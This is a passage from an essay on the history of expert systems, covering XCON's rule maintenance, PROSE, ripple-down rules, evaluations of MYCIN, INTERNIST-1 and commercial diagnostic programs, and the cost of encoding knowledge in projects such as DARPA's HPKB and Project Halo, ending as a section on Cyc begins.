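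Suppose DEC brings out a cabinet that takes a smaller power supply, needing 5 units of space. An engineer copies the rule, adds a condition that names the new cabinet, and changes the part number and the subtraction. Both rules now match an order for that cabinet, but only the new one fires because its conditions are more specific, although neither rule mentions the other. The new rule leaves 2 more units of free space than the old one would, so an old rule that adds an optional part when there is enough room may fire where it never did before. If the engineer forgets to copy the last action, no rule about power cords will match, and the computer will arrive without one, even though each rule may be true as a statement about hardware.

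These are hidden interactions, and OPS5, the language in which McDermott's group rewrote XCON in 1980, did little to contain them. Any OPS5 rule could match, change or delete anything in working memory, according to the manual for *RuleWorks*, a later language that limits what each block of rules can access. McDermott had grouped XCON's rules by subtask, but only through a condition in each rule, like the power-supply goal above. The engine still tested every rule on every cycle.

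McDermott measured how closely the rules depended on the sequence in which they fired. Excluding those that only printed output, there were 666 rules, and each could fire directly after about three others and directly before about three, on average. That makes about 2,000 possible steps from one rule to the next, and configuring a typical order took about 800 firings. If the average stayed at three, 6,200 rules would have more than 18,000 such steps.

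A maintainer also had to work out what each rule was for. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) cites Soloway and colleagues for the point that rule authors usually left a rule's function unspecified. In the power-supply rule, the condition about space is a physical limit and the condition about the goal controls the sequence, but the two look the same in the rule, and a maintainer has to know which is which before relaxing either.

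Writing rules one case at a time made this worse. McDermott thought there was no other way to get the knowledge, because the experts could say what was missing only when they saw the program make a mistake. But the resulting rules were convoluted. When McDermott's group rewrote the 750 rules in 1980, it eliminated about 150 by merging duplicates, generalising or simplifying. Another 150 became unnecessary for technical reasons, and the group added about 50 new ones. The work took four man-months, longer than the original prototype had taken, and McDermott expected to need more than one rewrite.

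Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, describe a program that turned astronomers' observing proposals into the detailed parameters needed for scheduling. Like XCON, it was written in OPS5, and they too traced maintenance problems to rules that affected each other through working memory. They proposed dividing the rules into groups, so that a maintainer needed to understand less of the system to make a change, and measuring how strongly the groups depended on each other.

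### RIME

DEC responded with a new rule language, RIME, and started to rewrite XCON in it. By then no one person could master all of DEC's product knowledge. Wright and colleagues, citing Judith Bachant of the XCON team, explain that the project divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range. This reduces how much a maintainer has to read before making a change, but it doesn't remove the need for the change.

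In 1987, while DEC was still writing the new version, Soloway and colleagues assessed whether it would be easier to maintain. They could compare how the two languages expressed the same knowledge and how easily a maintainer could find the rules that a change affected, but they couldn't know how many hours a change would take after several years of new products. Bachant was also assessing a language she had worked on. DEC had 59 maintenance staff in 1989, and although they looked after more than XCON, a staff of that size is not evidence that changes had come to require little work.

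Yen and colleagues applied a similar diagnosis in an experimental language called CLASP. In CLASP, a rule's action only names an operation, such as displaying the status of a car, and separate "methods" describe how to perform it in different situations. The programmer also states how the program should choose when several methods apply. In the car example, the program should show every warning that applies, not just the most specific one. CLASP thus records the purpose of a rule and the way to settle conflicts, both of which OPS5 left implicit. Yen and colleagues demonstrated CLASP on small examples, so it is unclear how much it would have helped with 6,200 rules.

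### PROSE at AT&T

AT&T faced a similar problem with telephone equipment. Its configurator, PROSE, processed its first order in August 1990, and Wright and colleagues report that some of the products it covered changed almost as fast as DEC's. PROSE's main product knowledge was written in C-Classic, a language for describing classes of things and the limits on them. The language has no true "or" and no "not", a restriction its designers accepted partly to keep reasoning fast.

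The first product was a system that routes digital telephone lines. One type of shelf in the system has seven slots, which hold line packs and monitoring packs. One statement in the knowledge base limits the number of line packs to seven minus the number of monitoring packs. Another calculates the number of line packs required by dividing the number of lines by 28 and subtracting the number of "common" packs, which supply power and interfaces. An order for 224 lines with one common pack requires 224/28 − 1 = 7 line packs. If the customer also wants two monitoring packs, the first statement allows only five line packs. C-Classic detects the contradiction, PROSE displays an error message, and the user decides which request to drop.

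The program can apply these statements in either order, because each adds a restriction and neither overwrites anything. A maintainer can change the slot limit without working out which other rule will fire next. C-Classic also checks the descriptions against one another when staff load the knowledge base, so it catches many mistakes before anyone enters an order. Wright and colleagues compare this to a compiler rejecting a program that misuses a data type.

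The best evidence that this helped is a major revision of the line-routing system soon after the launch. AT&T's developers changed only the knowledge base, and the new version was immediately available to all three groups of users: sales consultants preparing quotes, engineers specifying equipment, and clerks checking orders that customers had worked out themselves. Before PROSE, a manual specification for this product usually took seven to fourteen days to reach the factory.

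This is the developers' own account after about three years of use, and it lists lower costs as an expected benefit. Wright and colleagues give no figure for hours per change that could be compared with XCON's. Their product was also more regular, with up to nine frames in a row and thirteen types of frame. If someone copies a slot count wrongly from an engineering drawing, C-Classic will accept the error unless another statement contradicts it. The developers also had to write some functions by hand in C. The knowledge base made up only 15 percent of the first product's code, and the rest was conventional software that C-Classic did not check.

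### Ripple-down rules

Ripple-down rules are a way of correcting a rule base without editing old rules. The idea came out of frustration with Garvan ES1, an expert system in Sydney that added clinical comments to laboratory results from 1984 until at least 1989. Paul Compton and R. Jansen concluded that experts justify an answer in a particular context rather than really explain how they reached it, so a rule should apply only in the context in which the expert gave it.

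Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, illustrates the method with a rule that an animal that croaks is a frog. Given a toad that croaks and has short back legs, the program wrongly answers "frog". The expert enters "toad" and compares the animal with the program's stored record of the frog that prompted the rule. The expert then picks a feature that distinguishes them, such as the short back legs, and the program attaches the new rule to the frog rule as an exception.

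From then on, the program tests the exception only when an animal croaks, so the new rule can't affect the leopards. The program still classifies the stored frog as a frog. A rule's position determines when it applies, so the expert doesn't need to know the rest of the rule base.

Maintenance took very little time. An appendix to the book *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes a base of 3,000 rules that pathologists built over eight years. They spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year, or about two minutes per rule. The largest base had about 16,000 rules. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2011) found in one company's usage logs that experts could add knowledge very quickly whatever the size or age of the rule base. The logs came from Pacific Knowledge Systems, in which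 Compton has a small shareholding.

At two minutes each, XCON's 3,100 changes a year would have taken about 100 hours. But this comparison favors ripple-down rules, because the two minutes don't include the time a pathologist takes to notice a wrong comment and identify the reason. Commenting on blood tests is also easier than configuring computers, because a part placed in a cabinet uses up space that the next part needs, and comments have no such constraint.

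More importantly, most of the pathologists' rules seem to have filled gaps in a fairly stable subject. They did not have to keep up with a product range that changed by half every year. If a laboratory switched to a test with a different normal range, every branch that used the old numbers might need its own exception. Richards's animal example has the same repetition on a small scale. In the simplest version of the method, an expert who wants to add "amphibian" or "mammal" to each of the five answers has to override all five rules. A later version reduces this repetition by allowing several conclusions for each case.

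The method also depends on someone noticing that an answer is wrong. A pathologist checked the system's comments at the Sydney hospital that first used the method routinely. That system reached about 2,000 rules and ran for about four years, until the hospital installed new software that could not exchange cases with it.

### How much of the cost came from the domain

The work of keeping a configurator up to date depends on how often the world changes, how many written statements each change affects, and how long it takes to revise and check each statement. At DEC and AT&T, the products determined how often changes were needed, so better rules would not have spared either company this work. About 70 percent of the rules added to XCON in the second half of 1980 met new requirements, and AT&T saw a similar pace of change even though it used a quite different language. Some of AT&T's constraints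 came from marketing decisions, which no one could have deduced from the hardware.

The form of the rules affected how many statements each change touched and how long each change took. McDermott's rewrite suggests that about a fifth of the early rules were unnecessary, and PROSE and ripple-down rules suggest that a stricter structure can make revisions much more local. Nobody published hours per change for the same products in two languages, so we can't calculate how much of the maintenance work came from the domain and how much from the rule language. But the evidence fits the view that the domain made constant maintenance unavoidable and OPS5 meant that specialists had to do it.

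XCON's component descriptions were easier to maintain than its rules. They were kept in a separate database, with about eight properties for each component, and the staff who maintained them needed no special training. A wrong entry could still spoil an order, but the person correcting it did not have to think about which rule would fire next.

A bounded architecture with hand-maintained parts will need the same kind of upkeep, even if a neural network handles most of the task. Its scaffold may contain descriptions of tools, lists of permitted actions and rules about when to ask a person, and these go out of date when the tools or the organisation change. The amount of upkeep depends heavily on how much is written by hand. If half of 200 such statements change each year, someone must revise about two a week, compared with 60 a week for XCON. The work will also be easier if the facts most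 likely to change are in one place and the order in which the program reads them doesn't affect the result.

Learned components can increase maintenance as well as reduce it. *Paul Compton's home page* describes using ripple-down rules as a wrapper around another system, which may be a learned model. The model's answer stands unless an exception overrides it. This is an easy way to correct known errors, but the exceptions are specific to the mistakes of one version of the model. Retraining may remove some of those mistakes and introduce others, so maintainers have to retest the old exceptions even if nothing in the outside world has changed.

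## Medical evaluations: accuracy, brittleness and what a rule trace explains

When XCON made a mistake, the technicians assembling the computer had a good chance of noticing. A physician who follows a program's bad advice may never find out, because some patients recover on the wrong drug and specialists disagree about which drug is right. Developers of medical programs therefore had to formally compare them with physicians.

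### MYCIN and ten cases of meningitis

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested whether MYCIN could choose drugs for infectious meningitis before the laboratory had identified the organism. The judges did not know which prescriptions came from the program. This mattered because, according to Clancey's *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Yu and Fagan had written most of the meningitis rules. An earlier test on blood infections had not blinded its judges, and its results were hard to interpret.

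A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital, with at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from written summaries of the cases. The treatments the patients had received made up a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

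| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (out of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues report a significance test that rejects the idea that all ten prescribers, including the student, were equally good. The result therefore suggests that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists, but is too weak to show that it prescribed better.

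The judges often disagreed with one another, which helps explain why the winning score was only 65 percent. In all three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone and at least half the judges wanted a second drug. In one of those cases, the other four judges had chosen penicillin alone themselves. The hospital's physicians had avoided such objections by prescribing broadly. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

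Yu and colleagues credit part of the result to frequent updating. One case called for a drug combination that had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals, and MYCIN's rules already included it. The score therefore reflects a rule base that experts were actively maintaining, and is weak evidence of how the same rules would have performed five years later.

### Why hospitals did not use it

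The study did not establish whether physicians would accept the program, whether patients would do better, what it would cost or who would be legally responsible. Because every patient had infectious meningitis, it also could not show what MYCIN would do with a patient who had something else. And someone had already gathered the relevant facts into a summary, though gathering them is much of the work on a ward.

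*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, acknowledges that the program never went into routine use, even though they had built in conveniences such as spelling correction and abbreviated answers. In a survey of 200 physicians cited in *Explanation as a Topic*, good explanations were the most important requirement for a consultation program, but MYCIN could produce explanations on request, so a lack of them did not keep physicians away.

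The likely obstacles to using MYCIN were more practical. It covered only a few kinds of infection and ran on a research computer with no connection to hospital records, so somebody had to type in the answers to its questions. One printed consultation reached question 39. Nobody ran a trial that could separate the effects of these obstacles from those of physicians' distrust or legal worries. Most of these problems would have affected any medical program of the 1970s, however it stored its knowledge, so MYCIN's absence from hospital wards is weak evidence against rule-based systems.

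### INTERNIST-1 and the cases left out

INTERNIST-1, a program from the University of Pittsburgh, aimed to cover all of internal medicine. It reasoned from disease profiles instead of production rules. Its builders spent 15 person-years writing profiles of more than 500 diseases, each listing the findings that could occur in that disease. Each finding in a profile had one number for how strongly it suggested the disease and another for how often patients with the disease had it. Each finding also had a third number, the same in every profile, for how important it was to explain that finding.

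The program scores each disease by adding points for the findings the disease explains, then subtracting points for expected findings that are absent and for findings the disease leaves unexplained. It compares the highest-scoring disease only with its competitors, which are diseases that explain roughly the same findings. If the leader is at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, or has no competitor, the program diagnoses it. The program then sets aside the findings that this disease explains and repeats the process on the rest.

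Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, tested the program on difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. INTERNIST-1 got 25 of the 43 confirmed major diagnoses right, counting 8 where the correct disease was first on a list the program had not narrowed to one diagnosis. On the same basis, the hospital's clinicians got 28 right and the experts who had discussed the cases for the journal got 35. The program also named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, while each group of physicians named 13.

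These are respectable figures for a program with such simple arithmetic. But Miller and colleagues had started with 42 cases and dropped 23 because the program had no profile for at least one major diagnosis in each. They reasoned that it would be unfair to test the program on diseases it could not diagnose.

Testing the program only on cases whose diagnoses it covered is a reasonable way to test its reasoning, but a physician with a new patient can't select cases this way without already knowing the diagnosis. Miller and colleagues estimated that the profiles covered 70 to 75 percent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If the program found 58 percent of the diagnoses it covered and none of the others, its success rate on unselected cases of similar difficulty would be between 41 and 44 percent. The real figure could be lower, since a missing disease might also lead the program to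 misattribute findings from a disease it did cover.

INTERNIST-1's most common error in the 19 cases was misattribution, which occurred six times. In one case, the program concluded that a patient had hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure, and attributed the patient's low potassium to it. Low potassium can help bring on the disorder, so the program should have looked for another cause of the low potassium. Its profile of the disorder listed causes and effects without distinguishing them. Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use.

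### Four commercial programs

By the 1990s physicians could buy diagnostic programs. Berner, Webster and colleagues tested DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (1994). Iliad and Meditel calculated probabilities with Bayes' theorem, while DXplain and QMR (a descendant of INTERNIST-1) scored associations between findings and diseases. Unlike MYCIN, none of the four worked mainly by chaining rules.

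Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases of real patients to test diagnostic programs. The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on the list of suggestions in 52 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the program. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* reports that the rate dropped to about 35 to 45 percent when only the first five or ten suggestions counted. On average, the experts considered only 19 to 37 percent of the suggestions relevant. Kassirer gave the programs a C in the title of an accompanying editorial, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (1994).

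Later studies produced broadly similar results. A 2016 meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, found pooled rates of 62 to 68 percent for DXplain, Iliad and QMR and 81 percent for Meditel, though results varied widely between individual studies.

The programs still had some value as prompts, since each suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts agreed were relevant but had not thought of. Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs suited physicians who could pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the others, but the study did not test whether physicians would do so. The cases were also harder than those physicians typically see, so the hit rates may underestimate the programs' accuracy in routine work.

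### Brittleness as a missing signal

A program can have a limited domain without being brittle. A pocket calculator can't divide by zero, but it displays an error when someone tries, so the user knows about the limit. A brittle system does well on the cases its authors planned for, but when a case falls outside them, it gives an answer in the usual form and with the usual confidence, without warning the user.

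INTERNIST-1's scoring shows how this can happen. In an invented case, a patient has four findings and a disease the program has no profile for. Disease A earns 50 points for explaining three of the findings and loses 40 for leaving a very important one unexplained, for a total of 10. Its only competitor earns 4 points for explaining one finding, loses 80 for the other three and loses 30 more because an expected symptom is absent, for a total of −106. The gap is 116 points, so the program concludes disease A, just as it would if A had scored 300. It then searches for a second disease to explain the remaining finding.

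The program did express doubt if it ran out of useful questions before any disease was far enough ahead. It then printed the candidates and a message that it could not decide among them. This warning covered only close competition between known diseases. The low total of 10 would have been a better hint that something was missing, but the rule for reaching a conclusion did not use it. Programs that use Bayes' theorem have a similar weakness if they divide all the probability among the diseases on their list, because any other disease then has a probability of zero.

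Users of the commercial programs also could not tell from the length of a list of suggestions whether a program was likely to have failed. Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, reanalysed the 105 cases and found that the programs' success depended on whether the disease was in the knowledge base and was unrelated to the number of diagnoses suggested.

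Adding more diseases reduces the problem, but even a disease with a profile can be poorly covered. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, DXplain's developers Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) tested a recent version, with more than 2,680 profiles, on 36 difficult unpublished cases. All 36 diagnoses had profiles, yet in nine cases the correct one did not make the top 25 however they entered the findings. One patient with a tear in the wall of the aorta had been in pain for three weeks, and the profile penalised such a long history too heavily. Another profile did not include an abnormal protein that the patient had. A user could not have predicted either failure from a list of covered diseases.

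None of these studies directly measured how the programs handled cases outside their domains. Yu and colleagues chose only meningitis patients, and Miller and colleagues removed cases whose diseases were missing from the program. The evidence for brittleness comes mostly from how the programs worked and from the 1996 analysis. Most of it concerns programs that were not rule-based, which suggests that the cause is a fixed list of possible answers, regardless of the notation.

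MYCIN's rules could fail in the same way. *Coccidioides*, a fungus that can cause meningitis, lives in the soil of California's San Joaquin Valley, so physicians look for it in people who have been there. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) describes an outbreak among people in the San Francisco Bay Area who had not travelled to the valley, after unusual winds carried the fungus to them. A rule that mentions only travel would not fire for these patients, but a physician who knows why travel matters can work out that wind could also expose people to the fungus.

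### Finding a fault with the trace

A trace can help an expert who already suspects an error. *Knowledge Based Systems*, a University of Calgary course page, reproduces a session with TEIRESIAS, a program that helped clinicians correct MYCIN's rules. MYCIN had named *Pseudomonas* as a possible cause of an infection, and the clinician disagreed. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule responsible, which had fired partly because the organism's category was unknown. The clinician said the category should have been *Enterobacteriaceae*. TEIRESIAS then listed the rules that could have concluded this and marked the condition that had kept each one from firing. The clinician judged that all of these rules were correct and that none should have fired, so a rule was missing.

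Only a few answers were needed to trace a wrong diagnosis to a specific gap in the rule base. The final diagnosis alone would not have shown whether a rule was missing or faulty. But the clinician made all the medical judgements, including that each displayed rule was true.

### The tetracycline rule

Clancey found out how much the rules left to the reader when he tried to teach with them. His program GUIDON used MYCIN's rules and explanations to tutor medical students, and he was surprised at how little the explanations could do for a student. One rule had puzzled him since 1975:

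"If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline."

Clancey understood every word of MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children but could not see why it was correct. Tetracycline binds to growing bone and permanently blackens developing teeth. People don't want black teeth, so physicians avoid giving the drug to young children. The rule links the child's age directly to the decision and omits the reasons in between. If a physician asked why MYCIN had rejected tetracycline, the program could accurately show the rule and the child's age, but not the medical reason for the rule.

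An auditor reading that trace can confirm that the program applied the rule properly, but would have trouble with several other questions.

- Is 8 the right age? Clancey's 1993 recollection of the rule puts the limit at 7, and nothing in the rule helps a reader choose between the two. Someone who knew the reason could look up when the permanent teeth finish forming.
- When should a physician break the rule? Clancey points out that if the infection might kill the child and tetracycline would cure it, discoloured teeth are an acceptable price. The rule gives no indication that the harm it prevents is mostly cosmetic.
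- Does the rule cover everyone it should? An unborn baby's teeth are developing too, so the same reasoning applies to pregnant women, but a rule about the patient's age would not lead anyone to check for that.

Wallis and Shortliffe give another example, a rule for treating serious *Pseudomonas* infections with carbenicillin and a second antibiotic. The rule omits that the two drugs work better together than separately, so a maintainer trying to reduce unnecessary prescribing could easily delete one of them from the rule.

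Certainty factors had a similar problem. They were supposed to measure evidence, but Clancey found that in rules about causes they generally mixed probability with costs and benefits. A rule's author might raise the factor for an organism because missing it would be dangerous. A reader who sees 0.4 can't tell how much of it reflects evidence and how much reflects caution, so they can't check it against hospital records.

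Some rule conditions had little to do with medical evidence. One rule concludes that certain bacteria are likely if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition is there to stop the program from asking whether a child drinks. MYCIN also tried the rules for a goal in the order in which they were entered, so a student who saw it ask about neurosurgery before alcoholism might mistakenly read a diagnostic strategy into that order.

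Clancey's group later rebuilt the rule base as NEOMYCIN, which kept the diagnostic strategy separate from the medical facts. The group needed many hours with the original authors to work out what their rules were for. An outside auditor, or a maintainer who arrived after the authors had left, would not have had that help.

### Keeping the reasons that produced the rules

One response was to have the computer write the rules and record how it did so. William Swartout did this with XPLAIN, which reconstructed part of a program that gave advice on the heart drug digitalis. Neches, Swartout and Moore (1985) extended the approach in *Enhanced Maintenance and Explanation of Expert Systems Through Explicit Models of Their Development* and called the result the Explainable Expert Systems framework.

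In their framework, developers describe the facts of the domain in one place and general problem-solving methods in another, instead of writing the working rules directly. An automatic program writer combines the two into the expert system and records each step. The system can then explain its advice using this record as well as the trace of the current case.

For tetracycline, the facts might be that the drug discolours teeth that are still forming, and that children's teeth form until about the age of 8. A general method might be to avoid drugs that cause lasting harm to the kind of patient being treated, unless the infection is more dangerous than that harm. The program writer would use these to derive the age limit and the exception that MYCIN's rule omitted. An auditor could then check the medical facts against the literature and discuss the general method separately.

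The record also has an advantage over a comment attached to a finished rule. A false comment next to the tetracycline rule doesn't change how the rule works, so the mistake may last for years. In the framework of Neches and colleagues, the reason is an input to the rule, so removing the statement about teeth and running the program writer again would also remove the age limit.

This makes maintenance easier in principle, but rule writers have more to write and may not know what to say. Clancey reports that physicians often could not say why rules they believed and followed were correct. The chain of reasons can also continue indefinitely. The account of tetracycline soon leads to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, and the writer has to stop somewhere. The auditor then has to take the last statement on trust or find outside evidence for it. Neches and colleagues worked with research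 prototypes, so we can't tell from their results how much work it would take to supply reasons for thousands of rules.

MYCIN's trace was necessary for an audit, because without it the clinician using TEIRESIAS could not have located the missing rule. But the auditor also had to supply the reasons for the rules and notice when the rules did not cover a patient. Even a full set of reasons would not have identified those patients. By 1993 Clancey no longer saw justifications as objective proof that a rule was correct, and wanted them to record what had been wrong with the previous version. He also wrote that if he could start again, he would give MYCIN to medical students and challenge them to defeat it with new cases from the clinic and explain why it had failed.

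## Experiments and projects that measured the cost of writing knowledge down

Recording the reasons for MYCIN's rules would have lengthened what was already the slowest part of building an expert system, which Edward Feigenbaum called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Gaines's *Designing Expert Systems for Usability* quotes a 1983 textbook's explanation of the bottleneck. The knowledge engineer knows far less about the subject than the expert, and the words that experts use with novices are often inadequate for solving problems, so the two have to develop a better vocabulary together. Douglas Lenat, one of the textbook's editors, started Cyc in 1984.

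Experts also have trouble describing their own skill. According to Gaines, they may be unaware of part of what they do, be unable to put it into words, describe it wrongly, or leave out conditions that always hold where they work. Suppose a baker tells an interviewer to knead dough for ten minutes, but actually stops when the dough feels elastic. The baker's usual flour makes dough that feels elastic after ten minutes, so nobody notices the mistake. A program that follows the stated rule will fail with flour that needs a different kneading time.

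People can pass on skills without stating them. A trainer can tell an apprentice whether each attempt was right without understanding the skill in detail. Ripple-down rules use this, because the expert only has to correct an answer and point out a difference between two cases. Training a neural network on examples can make interviewing the expert unnecessary.

Gaines and John Boose founded a series of workshops on the bottleneck in 1986. By 2000, the series had included 30 meetings and more than 1,000 papers, according to Gaines (2000), *Knowledge Science and Technology*. Gaines also describes an expert system at the drug company Eli Lilly that monitored fermentation tanks and saved one specialist 40 hours a month. A narrow system like this could save enough time to justify the interviews needed to build it. It was less clear whether writing down a whole subject was practical, and several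 large projects produced figures on how much work that took.

### How fast DARPA's contractors wrote axioms

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran its High Performance Knowledge Bases programme for three years, ending in 1999, with a budget of $34 million. DARPA wanted developers to be able to quickly build knowledge bases of about a million axioms, meaning formal statements of either facts or rules. In one test, programs answered questions about an invented crisis between Iran and Saudi Arabia. The contractors knew the general form of the questions in advance, but not the exact questions.

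*Ontology Construction Tool Kit* (Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues, 2000) describes the part built by the research institute SRI International. Its knowledge base had about 3,000 axioms just before the first test, 7,000 at the end of the first year and 30,000 at the end of the project. In another test, programs looked for ways round destroyed bridges and blocked tunnels. George Mason University's knowledge base for this task grew from 11,841 simple statements to 20,324 in two weeks. These rates are impressive, but calculating the effort per axiom would also require the staff hours.

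The programme also measured how much the teams could reuse. SRI started from an ontology (an organised set of concepts and relations) of about 3,000 general terms, taken mostly from Cyc. If a new knowledge base needs 100 terms and 20 of them are already in the old one, the reuse rate is 20 percent. *Using Prior Knowledge* (Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues, 2000) reports a rate of 22 percent for statements about classes and relations, 29 percent for if-then rules, and about 15 percent across all kinds of statement.

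The rate varied greatly by subject. The ontology already had every term that SRI needed for time and for paths such as pipelines, but only some of the terms it needed for actions and interests. *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?* (Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues, 1999) had also found in the first year that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others.

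Reusing a term takes work, because an engineer has to find it and understand it first. One question was whether Iran had launched ballistic missiles in wartime since the Shah's reign. SRI could reuse the terms for who performed an action and what device they used, but had to add "ballistic missile". The printed formal version still leaves out "in wartime", so it would also count a peacetime launch. Two teams could also represent the same thing differently. SRI and Stanford had different ways of stating that one party supported another's action, and they held a meeting to choose between them. Chaudhri and colleagues add that knowledge engineers prefer their own representations to other people's.

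SRI used templates to reduce the labour of writing new axioms. Someone with little training in logic could enter a line stating that countries impose sanctions to deter global threats, and a program could expand it into full axioms. This worked well for questions with the same structure. Of ten sample questions about why countries and groups act as they do, six fitted the template. The others needed different knowledge or their own solutions.

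### Three teams sit a chemistry examination

Project Halo measured the cost in dollars of encoding a textbook and tested the resulting programs on an exam. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, Vulcan Inc., paid for it as a step towards a program that could answer questions across the sciences. In the pilot, SRI, Cycorp (the developer of Cyc) and the German company Ontoprise each had four months to encode the same 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The teams then spent two weeks translating 100 new questions into formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations neither added nor omitted information. The questions, which the programs then answered, were in the style of the Advanced Placement exam, which American school students take for university credit.

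*Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) gives the pilot scores as between 30 and 50 percent correct. SRI came first, slightly ahead of Ontoprise, with Cycorp third. SRI's result, extrapolated to the whole syllabus, was equivalent to a grade of 3 out of 5, close to the human average of 2.82. This was better than Vulcan had expected.

The participants estimated that each team spent about $10,000 per page, or about $700,000 in total. At that rate, a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million. Ontoprise's finished system had 345 axioms for answering questions and 138 rules for explaining the answers, so each axiom or rule cost very roughly $1,500. That figure includes understanding the chemistry and testing the system, which took much more effort than typing in rules.

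The teams then tried to find the cause of every lost mark, using a list of failure types that Friedland, Allen and colleagues (2004), in *Towards a Quantitative Platform Independent Analysis of Knowledge Systems*, describe. They drew lessons about three problems:

- Modelling errors were common to all three systems. An engineer had encoded something incorrectly, missed an assumption that chemists make, or chosen the wrong level of detail. SRI had employed four chemists from the start and seemed to benefit, and the other teams said they would do the same next time.
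- Explanations scored lower than answers. Some of Cycorp's were over 16 pages long, with the important chemistry buried among trivial steps.
- Speed was hard to predict. The first full run took about two hours for Ontoprise's system, five for SRI's and more than twelve for Cycorp's.

All three systems also failed badly on a question about the difference between the subscript 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of the formula. They had enough knowledge to work out the difference but no way to compare the two, so adding more facts about chemistry would not have fixed the problem.

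### Letting scientists enter the knowledge

Projects would need fewer knowledge engineers if scientists could enter knowledge themselves. DARPA's Rapid Knowledge Formation programme pursued this idea after 1999, and one of its products was the SHAKEN system. One programme evaluation covered only about ten pages of a biology textbook and did not use an established examination. Halo's second phase used some of SHAKEN's methods in a new system, AURA, and tested them more thoroughly.

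A biologist using AURA draws a diagram that, for example, links "eukaryotic cell" to "nucleus" by "has part". The program translates this into a logical statement that every eukaryotic cell has a nucleus. It also guesses when two items in a diagram are the same thing, which fills in details the biologist left out. Gunning and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses can be wrong, but say that errors are rare and that the labour saved is worth the risk. An auditor would still need to know which conclusions depended on a guess.

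Gunning and colleagues compared experienced users with nine newcomers, mostly graduate students or graduates, who had 20 hours of training and about 120 hours to enter knowledge. In biology, they then gave one of the better newcomers more time and limited an experienced biologist to 120 hours. The four scores below are for questions that the person who entered the knowledge had not seen.

| Who entered 44 pages of biology | Hours of entry | Correct answers |
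|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 120 | 21% |
| Same newcomer | 300 | 60% |
| Experienced biologist | 120 | 60% |
| Experienced biologist | about 600 | 76% |

The newcomer gained 39 percentage points from 180 extra hours, or about one point for every five hours. For the experienced biologist, the difference between 120 and 600 hours was 16 points, or one for every 30 hours. These figures are rough because each comparison involves one person, but they suggest that experience saved a lot of time at first and that the last few points took many more hours each.

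The questions in the table were also relatively easy for AURA, because the evaluators had chosen ones that suited its reasoning. On all the new biology questions, the experienced biologist's knowledge base scored 47 percent. The equivalent chemistry score was 18 percent, partly because the chemist had tuned the knowledge base to the practice questions and covered the rest of the syllabus poorly. Replacing the knowledge engineer with a subject expert therefore did not eliminate gaps in coverage.

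A team of three biologists in India did much better, scoring 75 percent on all the new biology questions. Two knowledge engineers trained them, and at first those engineers needed constant support from AURA's developers. Together the biologists spent roughly 360 hours, about as much as three newcomers. That is about 8 hours per page, compared with nearly 14 for the experienced biologist working alone. At these rates, one person could enter a 1,000-page textbook in about four to seven years, which is well within a company's means. But this estimate excludes the work of building AURA and its library of general concepts.

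The scores also exclude the users' work in formulating questions. One examination question described a cell seen through an electron microscope and offered four possible cell types. The user had to recognise that the microscope was irrelevant and enter a separate yes-or-no question for each type. Users also knew the correct answers, so they could tell when a rewording had worked. Gunning and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper limit.

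No individual author's knowledge base scored above 80 percent, even on the practice questions. AURA could not handle diagrams or some kinds of procedure, and it relied on users to supply common sense. Spending more hours entering knowledge could not remove those limits. Vulcan planned to encode a complete biology textbook next, but RRID, a registry of research resources, listed Project Halo's resource as no longer in service in July 2025.

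### Cyc

Lenat hoped to escape the bottleneck by writing down general knowledge once, for every later program to use. He started Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He thought expert systems were brittle because they had no general knowledge to use when their specialised rules didn't cover a case. For instance, a program that schedules cargo helicopters can't help plan an evacuation unless it includes the fact that helicopters can carry people.

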